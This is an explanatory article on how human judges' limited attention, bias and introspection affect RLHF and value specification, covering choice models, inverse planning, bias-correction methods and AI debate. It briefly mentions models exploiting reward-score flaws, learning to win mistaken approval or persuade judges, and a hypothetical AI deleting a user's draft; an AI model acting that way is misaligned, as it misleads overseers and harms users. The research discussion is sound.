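# Human cognitive limits and the specification of values for AI

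## What it means to specify values through limited human judgement

AI developers cannot write down everything people want from these systems, so they ask people to judge examples. On compar:IA, a public service of the French government, a visitor types a question and two anonymous language models answer it side by side. The visitor can vote for one answer or declare the two equal. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of the service's records, counted a final vote in 36% of conversations. The votes become French-language preference data, which a developer can use to train a model to write the kind of answer people pick.

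Suppose a parent asks an AI how much fever medicine to give a small child and gets two answers to choose between. The first is short and correct, while the second is warmer and better organised but gets the dose slightly wrong. The parent can't check the dose, reads both answers in under a minute and votes for the second. The recorded vote doesn't distinguish a liking for warmth from a failure to spot the mistake, so a developer who trains on it rewards both the warmth and the mistake.

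Paid annotators do the same work in volume, and the time they take varies widely with the material. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports about 45 seconds per example when annotators only had to choose between two answers. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, for the same kind of choice when the questions were deliberately hard and both answers were long.

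Value specification is the process of conveying to an AI system what people want from it, by telling it, showing it or training it. People can do this through comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and written rules. The judges are the people whose comparisons, ratings or verdicts developers use to train or check a system. They have little time, make systematic mistakes, and often cannot say why they chose as they did. Researchers disagree about how AI designers should respond to these limits.

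### How a comparison becomes training data

The main method for learning from comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns a score from people's comparisons of a model's outputs and then trains the model on that score. It began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) began with the problem that a task such as scrambling an egg is hard to capture in a formula. People can often recognise good performance even when they can't define or demonstrate it. So the researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

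OpenAI carried the method over to a general-purpose language model with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a procedure that became the standard recipe:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The dataset for this step held about 13,000 prompts.
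2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt in a second set, of about 33,000. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. On these pairs the developers trained a reward model: a learned function that predicts which output people would prefer, by giving each answer a single number.
3. The model answered a third set of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting far from the model of the first step, because a model that pursues the score too hard ends up exploiting the score's flaws.

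In the third step, the reward model replaces the human judges, and it can pass on their mistakes along with their preferences.

The method did well on the measure its developers chose. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the developers had hired only about 40 contractors, who had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts had meant. Ouyang and colleagues therefore described the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and not to broader "human values".

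RLHF is now a smaller part of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; web version revised September 2026) divides the training that follows a model's initial training on text into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, covers style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The newest kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits domains such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers have also begun to use AI models for some of the feedback that people used to give. Human comparisons therefore matter most where no program can determine which answer is better, which is also where the judge's errors are hardest to detect.

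### The choice model

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, in the form that Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give it, is

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, meaning how good each is by the judge's own standards, and the rationality parameter β measures how reliably the judge picks the answer with the higher reward. If A's reward is higher by 1, the judge chooses A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 52.5% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the probability of choosing A approaches 100%. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the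 probability that one beats the other.

In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, observing the choices and searching for rewards that would have made them likely. If the reward model scores A one point above B (with β = 1) and the judge chose A, the training penalty is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the judge chose B, the penalty is −ln(0.27), or 1.31, and the training algorithm moves the two scores towards each other. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the judges' choices.

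The formula uses only the product of β and the reward gap, so a gap of 1 at β = 0.1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 0.1 at β = 1. Closely split votes could therefore come from a careful judge comparing two nearly equal answers or a careless judge comparing two very different ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can estimate β without some known rewards to calibrate against, and that researchers commonly set it to 1.

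Christiano and colleagues had already found that the unmodified formula underestimates human error. It predicts that mistakes vanish as the gap between two options widens, but real judges sometimes press the wrong button on an easy pair. The researchers therefore assumed that a judge answers at random in 10% of cases, which caps the predicted chance of a correct choice at 95% however large the gap.

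### Bounded rationality and three limits

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term bounded rationality in the 1950s for choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. He contrasted this agent with the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all the options, foresees their consequences and can work out which is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* repeats his example of a chess player, who would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe to play by exhaustive calculation. Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they look through the options until they find one that is good enough.

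The logistic formula can accommodate satisficing. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) considers a person whose choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average, and assumes nothing else about that person. The pattern of choice that adds the fewest further assumptions is the Boltzmann distribution, of which the logistic formula is the two-option case. A larger shortfall means a lower β. This is a respectable justification for the formula, but it depends on knowing only the size of the shortfall. Psychologists know more about people than that, and three limits on human judgement matter particularly for judges of AI systems.

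The most obvious limit is attention. A driver on a busy street takes the first parking space that will do, because a slightly better one isn't worth the effort of searching the whole neighbourhood. A judge comparing two long answers, with more items waiting, has the same reason to skim. Skimming is sensible for the judge, but it leaves the developer with a verdict on text that nobody fully read.

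Bias pushes judgements in a particular direction. After seeing the wreckage of an airliner on television, viewers overestimate the danger of flying. Their errors fall on the same side of the true risk because the same pictures influenced them all. Horter and colleagues point out that mental shortcuts like this one trade accuracy for speed and that people rely on them more under time pressure, so giving judges short deadlines can worsen their bias as well as reduce their attention.

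Introspection is limited in that people can give false reasons for their own choices. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, which *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) recounts, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they instead cited differences between the stockings that did not exist. A developer who asks judges to explain their votes may collect similarly false explanations. *Aligning to Illusions* also tests annotators for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice.

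### Random and systematic error

These limits produce random and systematic errors, which developers need to remedy differently. Random errors vary in direction, so the same judge may err one way today and another way tomorrow. Systematic errors go in the same direction across people or occasions, so averaging does not remove them.

Preference data contain a lot of random error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same answer 68% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally hard and the two occasions were independent, a person who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would match their earlier choice at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The 80% is only a rough estimate, because the sample had just 75 comparisons and real comparisons differ in difficulty. Different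 people agree with each other at similar rates. Ouyang and colleagues measured 73% agreement among the contractors who produced their training data.

The standard remedy is to ask several people. RLHF treats disagreement among them as noise around a fixed preference, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains, and with enough votes the noise cancels out. In practice the panels are small. For the related job of testing models, Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* puts the usual number at one to five raters per item.

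If five judges vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right (0.309, 0.360 and 0.168). But on some questions a shared bias might leave each judge right only 40% of the time, as might happen with the confident but wrong dose of fever medicine. The same calculation then gives 32%, so the majority is right less often than a single judge, and adding more judges would lower its accuracy further.

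| Judges voting | Majority right if each judge is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

The logistic formula cannot represent the right-hand column. With any positive β, it predicts that the better answer will get more than half of the votes, however small the gap and however tired the judge. A reward model fitted at β = 1 to a large number of votes that are right 40% of the time will predict the votes accurately, but it will give the worse answer a reward about 0.4 higher. Lowering β does not fix this, because it changes the size of the gap but not the order of the answers.

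It is harder to establish how much of the error in real feedback leans this way, because the data rarely include correct answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the people whose answers were most inconsistent from two datasets of human ratings. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent raters had merely scattered around the same average as everyone else, removing them would have left that average roughly unchanged, so this is good evidence that their errors had a direction. It is weaker evidence about who was right, and simply having fewer raters can change the result of a close vote.

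Consistency is also an imperfect test. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one judge who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another who always reads it as "emotionally supportive". Each will be consistent from week to week, but a developer who averages their votes is combining answers to different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard assumptions probably hold well enough when one answer is clearly better than the other. The problems arise on contested and unfamiliar questions, which are also where developers most need to know what people value.

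### Three views on what designers should do

One view is that AI designers should model people's errors and correct for them. Horter and colleagues, for instance, lower β for the individual comparisons that a language model flags as probably biased. Irving and Askell (2019) argue that designers should ask people better questions and help them answer, so that the judgements are sounder before training starts. A third view is that people's present preferences are the wrong target. One alternative target is idealised values, meaning what a person would want with better information and reasoning than they have. Another, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is the norms that suit an AI system's social role, such as that of a good assistant.

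These views differ partly on questions of psychology. Horter and colleagues assume that a true preference lies beneath the biased answer. If people instead form their preferences while they answer, influenced by the wording, a designer has no fixed preference to recover. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a research workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists the question of what human feedback measures among the field's open problems. Even a person with settled preferences makes mistakes, which raises the question of whether an observer who sees only behaviour can tell the preferences from the mistakes.

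AI assistance is useful if it makes human judges more accurate, but dangerous if it mainly makes them easier to persuade. When developers train a model on the judges' verdicts, it learns whatever wins approval, including approval given in error. AI systems can also produce far more work than people have time to read, and Voudouris and colleagues ask how people giving only a weak or sparse signal could supervise systems that outperform them.

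The remaining question is who has the authority to decide what counts as an error. A designer must make that decision before correcting a judgement, rewriting a question to get better answers, or replacing present preferences with idealised ones. The parent who voted for the warmer answer would presumably want the developer to discount the vote as evidence about the dose. It is much less clear whether the parent would also want the developer to discount the preference for warmth, and the three views differ on who should decide.

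## The view that AI should model people's errors and correct for them

A doctor who knows that a patient always understates pain treats that patient's report of four out of ten as a six. Some AI researchers want to handle people's comparisons, ratings and demonstrations in the same way. A developer who knows how people go wrong can use even a flawed choice as evidence of what the person values.

There is a good case for modeling people's errors and correcting for them. The logistic formula already models human error, but poorly, because it allows only for random slips. With a better model, judges could keep answering as quickly as before, with no extra work. The model could also be applied to existing records, such as past purchases or votes, where nobody can go back and ask a better question.

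People make this kind of correction all the time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A friend would not mistake the habit for what the person values, but a program could make that mistake even while predicting the smoking almost perfectly.

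### Inverse planning

Evans and colleagues turned the friend's reasoning into an algorithm. Planning runs forward, from what a person wants and believes to what the person does. Inverse planning runs the other way. The observer starts with a large set of possible people, each with a different combination of desires, beliefs and planning habits. For each of them the observer calculates how likely that person would be to act as the real person did, and then applies Bayes' rule:

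P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person).

The AI gives more probability to explanations under which the person would probably have acted this way, and less to the others. This leaves a range of possible explanations, which can stay wide when the behaviour is ambiguous.

The algorithm models random slips with a noise parameter that does the same job as β. It also allows for two kinds of systematic error. One is false belief. A person who walks to a noodle shop, not knowing it has closed, and then eats somewhere else may well have wanted noodles. The other is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to whatever is immediately available. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their minds and take the $100.

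### A worked example

The usual formula for hyperbolic discounting is

V = R/(1 + kt),

where R is the reward, t is the delay before it arrives, k measures the person's impatience and V is how attractive the reward seems now. Suppose that k is 1 and that a person is walking towards a doughnut shop. The doughnut is worth 6 to this person. Walking past it brings a health benefit worth 10, which arrives two steps later than the doughnut would.

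| Distance from the shop | Doughnut | Health benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 6/6 = 1.0 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| 2 steps | 6/3 = 2.0 | 10/5 = 2.0 |
| At the door | 6/1 = 6.0 | 10/3 = 3.3 |

From five steps away, the person prefers to walk past. The two options are equally attractive at two steps, and at the door the doughnut seems almost twice as attractive as walking past, although the rewards have not changed. Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, could not produce this reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. The value of both options would grow at the same rate as the person approached, and their order would stay the same.

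Suppose an observer sees only what happens at the door. The discounted values differ by 2.67 in the doughnut's favor, so a person who chooses by the logistic formula with β = 1 buys the doughnut 94% of the time. An observer who assumes rational choice concludes that the doughnut is worth 2.67 more than the health benefit, when by the person's own standards it is worth 4 less. Watching a hundred more visits would only make the observer more confident in this wrong answer, and a shopping assistant that relied on it would keep doughnuts in the house.

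An observer who knows about the discounting does better, but needs to see more than the choices made at the door. Those choices show only that the doughnut's reward minus a third of the health reward equals 2.67. Rewards of 6 for the doughnut and 10 for health fit, but so do 4 and 4, or 3 and 1. The observer also needs to see choices made further away. Five steps away, the person sets out to walk past the shop 56% of the time, which means that an eighth of the health reward minus a sixth of the doughnut's reward equals 0.25. Only 6 and 10 satisfy both equations. The observer can therefore recover the true values from behaviour that looks inconsistent, but needs to know the form of the bias and to see the same person in two situations that the bias affects differently.

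People also differ in whether they anticipate their own weakness. Evans and colleagues describe two simulated walkers, Alice and Beth, who both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. Beth knows she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who assumes rational choice must attribute Alice's path to chance and might conclude that Beth likes long walks. An inverse planning model that includes discounting can explain both paths as the result of a preference for the café and a temptation along the way.

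### The experiment with human subjects

To check whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues showed people the same maps and asked how they interpreted the walkers' behavior. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two earlier trips in which the walker went to the vegetarian café. They then rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's path, including temptation, wanting variety and enjoying a long walk. Temptation got the highest ratings in both cases, as people judged that Alice had given in to it and Beth had avoided it.

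In another experiment, the subjects saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. They now mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs (perhaps she didn't know the nearer doughnut shop was open) or a preference for one shop over another. The algorithm also ranked temptation below these explanations, because temptation produces such a path only if the walker's tastes are finely balanced.

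The most direct test of the approach used three trips by one walker, who went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking Beth's detour. An algorithm without discounting infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. The algorithm with discounting assigned a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the café, and 54% of 50 human subjects also chose the café as the walker's preference.

That 54% is too close to an even split to show that most people reason this way, though it shows that many people don't simply count visits. Agreement with human subjects is also limited evidence, because Alice and Beth were drawings on a grid and the subjects who judged them could have been wrong. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human intuition as a priority for further work.

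### What a known bias can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They simulated people with eight kinds of error, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and measured how much an observer with the correct model of each error could learn about the person's rewards.

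One test simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four possible reward settings, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged the same way under all four, so an observer could learn almost nothing about the setting from watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough and merged normally otherwise, so an observer who saw either behaviour could rule out some of the settings.

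Chan and colleagues measured this with mutual information, the observer's uncertainty about the reward before seeing the behaviour minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely settings, the initial uncertainty is ln 4, or about 1.39. The observer gained 0.004 from the far-sighted driver and 0.696 from the short-sighted one. The larger figure is about half the initial uncertainty, as expected from evidence that narrows four possibilities to two.

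Errors are also informative in ordinary comparisons. If a judge always picks the better of two answers, the choices show which one is better but not by how much. But if the judge follows the logistic formula, errors become less frequent as the gap in quality widens, so the size of the gap can be inferred from the error rate.

In simulated decision problems with randomly generated rules, seven of the eight kinds of error could make a person more informative than a rational one. The exception was a bias modelled on people's tendency to feel losses more than gains. These comparisons used the most favourable strength of each error, so they show that a bias can help an observer, but not that real people's biases do.

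Chan and colleagues also studied observers with the wrong model, and these results matter more in practice. When the simulated people made systematic errors but the observer assumed only random ones, its inferences were sometimes worse than its initial guess before seeing any behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off. An observer who assumes near-rational choice takes this as evidence that the larger reward isn't worth much to that person.

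An observer who assumed the right kind of error but the wrong strength often still did much better than one who assumed random error. In the doughnut example, if the observer thinks k is 0.5 when it is really 1, the two equations give rewards of about 9.0 for the doughnut and 12.8 for the health benefit. Both figures are wrong, but the observer still correctly ranks the health benefit above the doughnut.

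### Learning the error from data

A developer still has to find out which errors people make. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how a plausible guess can go wrong. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several nights without sleep. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a task will take. An AI system that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

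Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the error along with the reward. They treated a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. They trained a neural network to act as the planner by reproducing what simulated people did on small grid maps. They then kept the trained planner fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it behave as the person had.

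Inferring both how a person plans and what they value from their behaviour cannot work without further assumptions, because many combinations of planner and reward produce the same behaviour, as a later section discusses. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that the developer already knows the rewards on some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. The version that assumed near-optimality depended on that assumption. When the researchers removed the step that started the planner off near optimal, an agent acting on the inferred rewards collected almost none of the available reward.

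The results below come from the version with some known rewards. Each figure is the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent obtained by planning for the rewards it had inferred. The first two columns of figures used the same neural network. The last column used an exact calculation, with no learning, that assumed the person was close to optimal.

| Simulated person | Network, assuming random error | Network, learning the error | Exact calculation, assuming near-optimal choice |
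|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 74 | 87 | 98 |
| Overconfident | 71 | 82 | 98 |
| Discounts, doesn't foresee temptation | 74 | 91 | 96 |
| Discounts, doesn't foresee temptation, also random error | 77 | 99 | 48 |
| Overconfident, also random error | 84 | 79 | 9 |
| Average of all 12 types | 80 | 90 | 72 |

Learning the error did ten points better on average than assuming random error. But the network only imitated planning, and it did worse as a result. With the unbiased person, the exact calculation did 11 points better than the learned planner. The exact calculation also did better for every biased person who made no random errors, even though it had the wrong model of them, but it failed badly with some of the people who did make random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that developers would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human bias, at least until neural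 networks became better at planning.

### Errors that make sense given the cost of thinking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to supplying that knowledge as a list of known biases, because the list depends on what psychologists happen to have discovered and a missing bias leads to wrong inferences. If an AI instead learns biases from data, without limits on what counts as a possible error, absurd explanations will fit the data as well as sensible ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using resource rationality to narrow the possibilities.

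Resource rationality, a framework developed by the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, treats people as making the best use of limited thinking. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives the formal version. Out of all the mental strategies a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking.

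Suppose a judge can either skim two answers in one minute, with a 70% chance of a correct verdict, or check them for six minutes, with a 90% chance. A correct verdict is worth 10 points to the judge, and each minute spent subtracts some points. If a minute subtracts 0.5, skimming scores 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 and checking scores 9 − 3 = 6, so the judge skims. If a minute subtracts only 0.2, skimming scores 6.8 and checking scores 7.8, so the judge checks.

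If biases reflect a trade-off between how much a mistaken judgement matters and the time it would take to reduce the mistake, a developer can predict when errors will occur. They should be more common when the judge is busy, when checking takes longer and when little depends on the verdict. The developer also has a reason to trust a verdict more if the judge took time over it, and can rule out many strange hypotheses, such as that a person carefully works out the best option and then chooses the worst. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes biases in terms of this trade-off.

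Some experimental evidence supports the idea that errors under pressure follow a pattern. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) gave people puzzles to solve under different time limits. As the time shrank, people relied more on choices they had learned earlier, as a model of choice with limited resources predicted. If people who judge AI answers behave similarly, those in a hurry will favour the kind of answer that has usually been better in the past, perhaps the longer or tidier one.

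Resource rationality is difficult to apply because nobody can directly observe the cost of thinking. The judge who skims may value time highly, as in the example, or may value it little and not care much about the verdict. If a minute is worth 0.2 and a correct verdict only 4, skimming again wins, by 2.6 to 2.4. To find out how much the judge cares, a developer has to measure the value of the judge's time in some other way. A developer who can choose that value after seeing the behaviour can make almost any mistake look like a sensible way to save time.

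*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests a model of limited planning on records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, and the standard version assumes that people plan all the way to the end. Kim and colleagues instead used a mixture of planners that look different distances ahead, and let the mixture change with the situation. The share of people's actions that the method predicted correctly rose from 55% to 65% on the road and from 63% to 72% on the highway.

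This is good evidence that people plan over short and varying distances, but much weaker evidence that allowing for this corrects anyone's inferred values. The rewards that Kim and colleagues inferred correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway. When they reran either method from a different random starting point, its results agreed with each other only slightly better than this on the road, and about equally well on the highway. So the improved planner changed the predictions a good deal but the inferred rewards rather little. A program that copied people's actions without inferring any rewards predicted them best, at 69% on the road and 79% on the highway. A developer therefore can't judge a theory of what people value only by how well it predicts what they do.

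### Models of how a person weighs a choice

The planning methods suit behaviour that unfolds over several steps, but people who judge AI systems mostly make single comparisons. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studies how people make such comparisons. In the study, 55 people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as each patient's number of dependents, drinking habits and expected extra years of life.

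People often simplify such facts before comparing them. Some treat the number of dependents as a yes-or-no question, so that a parent of three counts the same as a parent of one. Others just count how many facts favour each patient. Cousins and colleagues built a model with two steps to match. In the first, the person edits each fact, for instance by ignoring it or by cutting it off at a threshold. In the second, the person adds up the edited facts and compares the totals:

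P(A over B) = σ(Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(bᵢ)).

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th facts about the two patients, hᵢ is the person's editing rule for that fact, and σ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function. The ordinary logistic model is the special case in which every editing rule multiplies the fact by a fixed weight. Cousins and colleagues showed that the two-step form follows from a few conditions on choice. One is that the effect of changing two facts about a patient can be worked out from the effects of changing each alone. They also considered a looser version in which one fact can alter how the person edits another.

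The two-step model recovered some interesting rules. One participant hardly cared about past crimes, treated any number of dependents above zero as nearly the same, and considered the extra years of life only when a patient had no dependents. An ordinary logistic model missed the thresholds and the interaction, but it was almost as accurate, predicting 76% of this participant's choices against 78% for the two-step model. Across all participants, the two-step model predicted 90% of choices in both studies, and the logistic model predicted 90% in one and 89% in the other. The two-step model's advantage was larger for simulated people whom the researchers had programmed to use such rules, at 89% against 85%.

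The two-step model is best understood as a more readable description of a person's choices, not a correction of them. A participant who counts three dependents the same as one may have been saving effort, and might be embarrassed to have the rule pointed out. Or they may believe that what matters is having anyone at all to care for. The same editing rule fits both cases, but a developer should correct for it only in the first.

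The conditions on choice also exclude some known errors. One condition requires that the order in which people see two options does not affect which one they choose. The shoppers who favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings violated this condition, and a model that assumes it cannot represent their bias.

### Changing β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues bring error correction to the training of language models. They keep the logistic formula but let the rationality parameter vary from one comparison to the next:

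β = logistic(k(θ − D)).

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that bias influenced the human choice. The trust placed in that choice, β, falls as D passes the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply it falls. (This k is unrelated to the k in the discounting formula.) In the larger of their two experiments, Horter and colleagues used θ = 0.4 and k = 30, which makes β 0.998 when D is 0.2 and 0.002 when D is 0.6. In effect, the method keeps choices with a low D and discards most of those with a high D.

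Horter and colleagues used test questions that resembled the Linda problem, a famous probability puzzle. Subjects read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The larger dataset had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to two answers, a correct one and one that a biased person would give. They then generated artificial human votes, with three for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer.

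When most of the votes are wrong, no fixed β can rank the correct answer first. Letting β vary can reverse the order because the votes no longer count equally. If the AI judge gives the three biased votes a β of 0.002 each and the correct vote a β of 0.998, the correct vote outweighs the other three and the correct answer gets the higher reward.

After training in this way, the language model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time. The same model had scored 42.4% before any of this training, and about 2% after training on the same votes with a fixed β. Choosing at random between the two answers would score 50%. The advantage depended on how lopsided the votes were:

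| Biased votes for each correct vote | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The training did not noticeably harm the model's performance on a separate test of truthfulness. The method also raised a second language model's score from 45.8% to 60.0%. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, the trained model did much better than the versions with a fixed β. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but the test contained only 21 questions, so this lead could have been due to chance.

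These are large effects, but the set-up was favourable. No human judge cast any of the votes. Real judges are not wrong three times out of four on every kind of question, and their errors are mixed with carelessness and differences of taste. Every question also had a correct answer, which the researchers used to score the results and to tune θ and k. For each bias, they also checked the AI judge on 20 questions with known answers, and reversed its estimates if they tended to be backwards. For most questions of value, a developer has no known answers to check against.

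The method also depended heavily on what the AI judge could detect. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model's score rose by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, barely better than guessing, the score rose by a point at most. Horter and colleagues point out that language models pick up human biases from their training, but they expect a model to spot a bias more easily than it can avoid one. That may be true of puzzles that psychologists have written about for decades, but it is less likely for biases that nobody has described.

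A further experiment on the smaller dataset varied what the AI judge assessed. When it assessed only whether a question was likely to provoke bias, the model scored 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. When it assessed the answer that the person had chosen, the model scored 54.6%. Knowing when people tend to err did not help here without knowing which answer was wrong. The AI judge was therefore supplying much of the information about which answer was correct, and on questions like these a developer could have asked the judge for the answer directly. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people said they preferred.

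Lowering β also loses information that inverse planning would keep. The observer outside the doughnut shop used the purchase and a model of temptation to infer how much the person valued health. Horter and colleagues' method would give the purchase little weight. Similarly, the parent voted for the warmer answer, which had the wrong dose of fever medicine. An AI judge that noticed the error would reduce the weight of the whole vote, including what it showed about the parent's liking for warmth. To keep that information, a developer would need to model how warmth and accuracy each affected the vote. Horter and colleagues' experiments could not test for this loss because the simulated judges had no preferences apart from their mistakes.

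## The view that people should be asked better questions and given help

The parent who voted for the wrong dose of fever medicine answered one broad question in under a minute. The developer could have shown the parent the dosing table from the packet and asked two narrower questions, about which answer gave the right dose and which was easier to read. The two votes would then have separated the parent's liking for a warm tone from the mistake about the dose, without any model of how parents go wrong.

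This view rests on evidence that people's errors depend on the question and the setting. OpenAI's blog post *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) notes that people's judgements of how wrong an action is can change when the question includes the word "morally", and that people choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complex. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the AI better norms.

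A developer who repairs people's answers afterwards has to know what kind of error they made, as the observer outside the doughnut shop did. Repair also can't supply knowledge the judge never had. With a perfect model of the parent, the developer would know that the vote was no evidence about the dose, but still wouldn't know the right dose.

Developers also have more freedom than most people who study human judgement. Social scientists usually want to know how people behave in everyday life, so they try not to interfere. Developers want the best judgement people can give, so they can train judges, give them tools or drop those who do badly. Irving and Askell (2019) make this point in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which argues that AI safety depends on experiments with people as well as on machine learning.

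### Why direct answers go wrong

Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, give several reasons why people may answer a direct question about values wrongly. One reason is bias, since a direct answer mostly reflects fast, intuitive judgement, when the developer also wants slow deliberation to play a part. People may also lack the necessary knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may take knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Finally, people have a limited capacity to think, and nobody can work out the best transit system for a city in a few minutes, even with all the facts.

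The fourth reason is that the right answer may depend on a community's customs. In the trust game, which economists use to study cooperation, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. In one community the right thing may be to return at least half. A researcher could learn this by asking past players how much the second player *should* return, but not by asking how much most players *do* return.

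Irving and Askell still think such questions have right answers, which are the answers a person would give after learning about their own biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are cautious about the idea because people may not have a consistent set of values underneath their errors. They also expect some disagreements between people to remain however long people reflect.

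### How debate works

A developer can improve a question by adding an argument to it. For example, they can ask whether someone prefers A or B in light of a particular argument, instead of only asking which they prefer. Irving and Askell would have competing AI systems find the arguments that matter.

In debate, two AI systems give opposing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so developers can train the systems to win much as they train programs to play Go.

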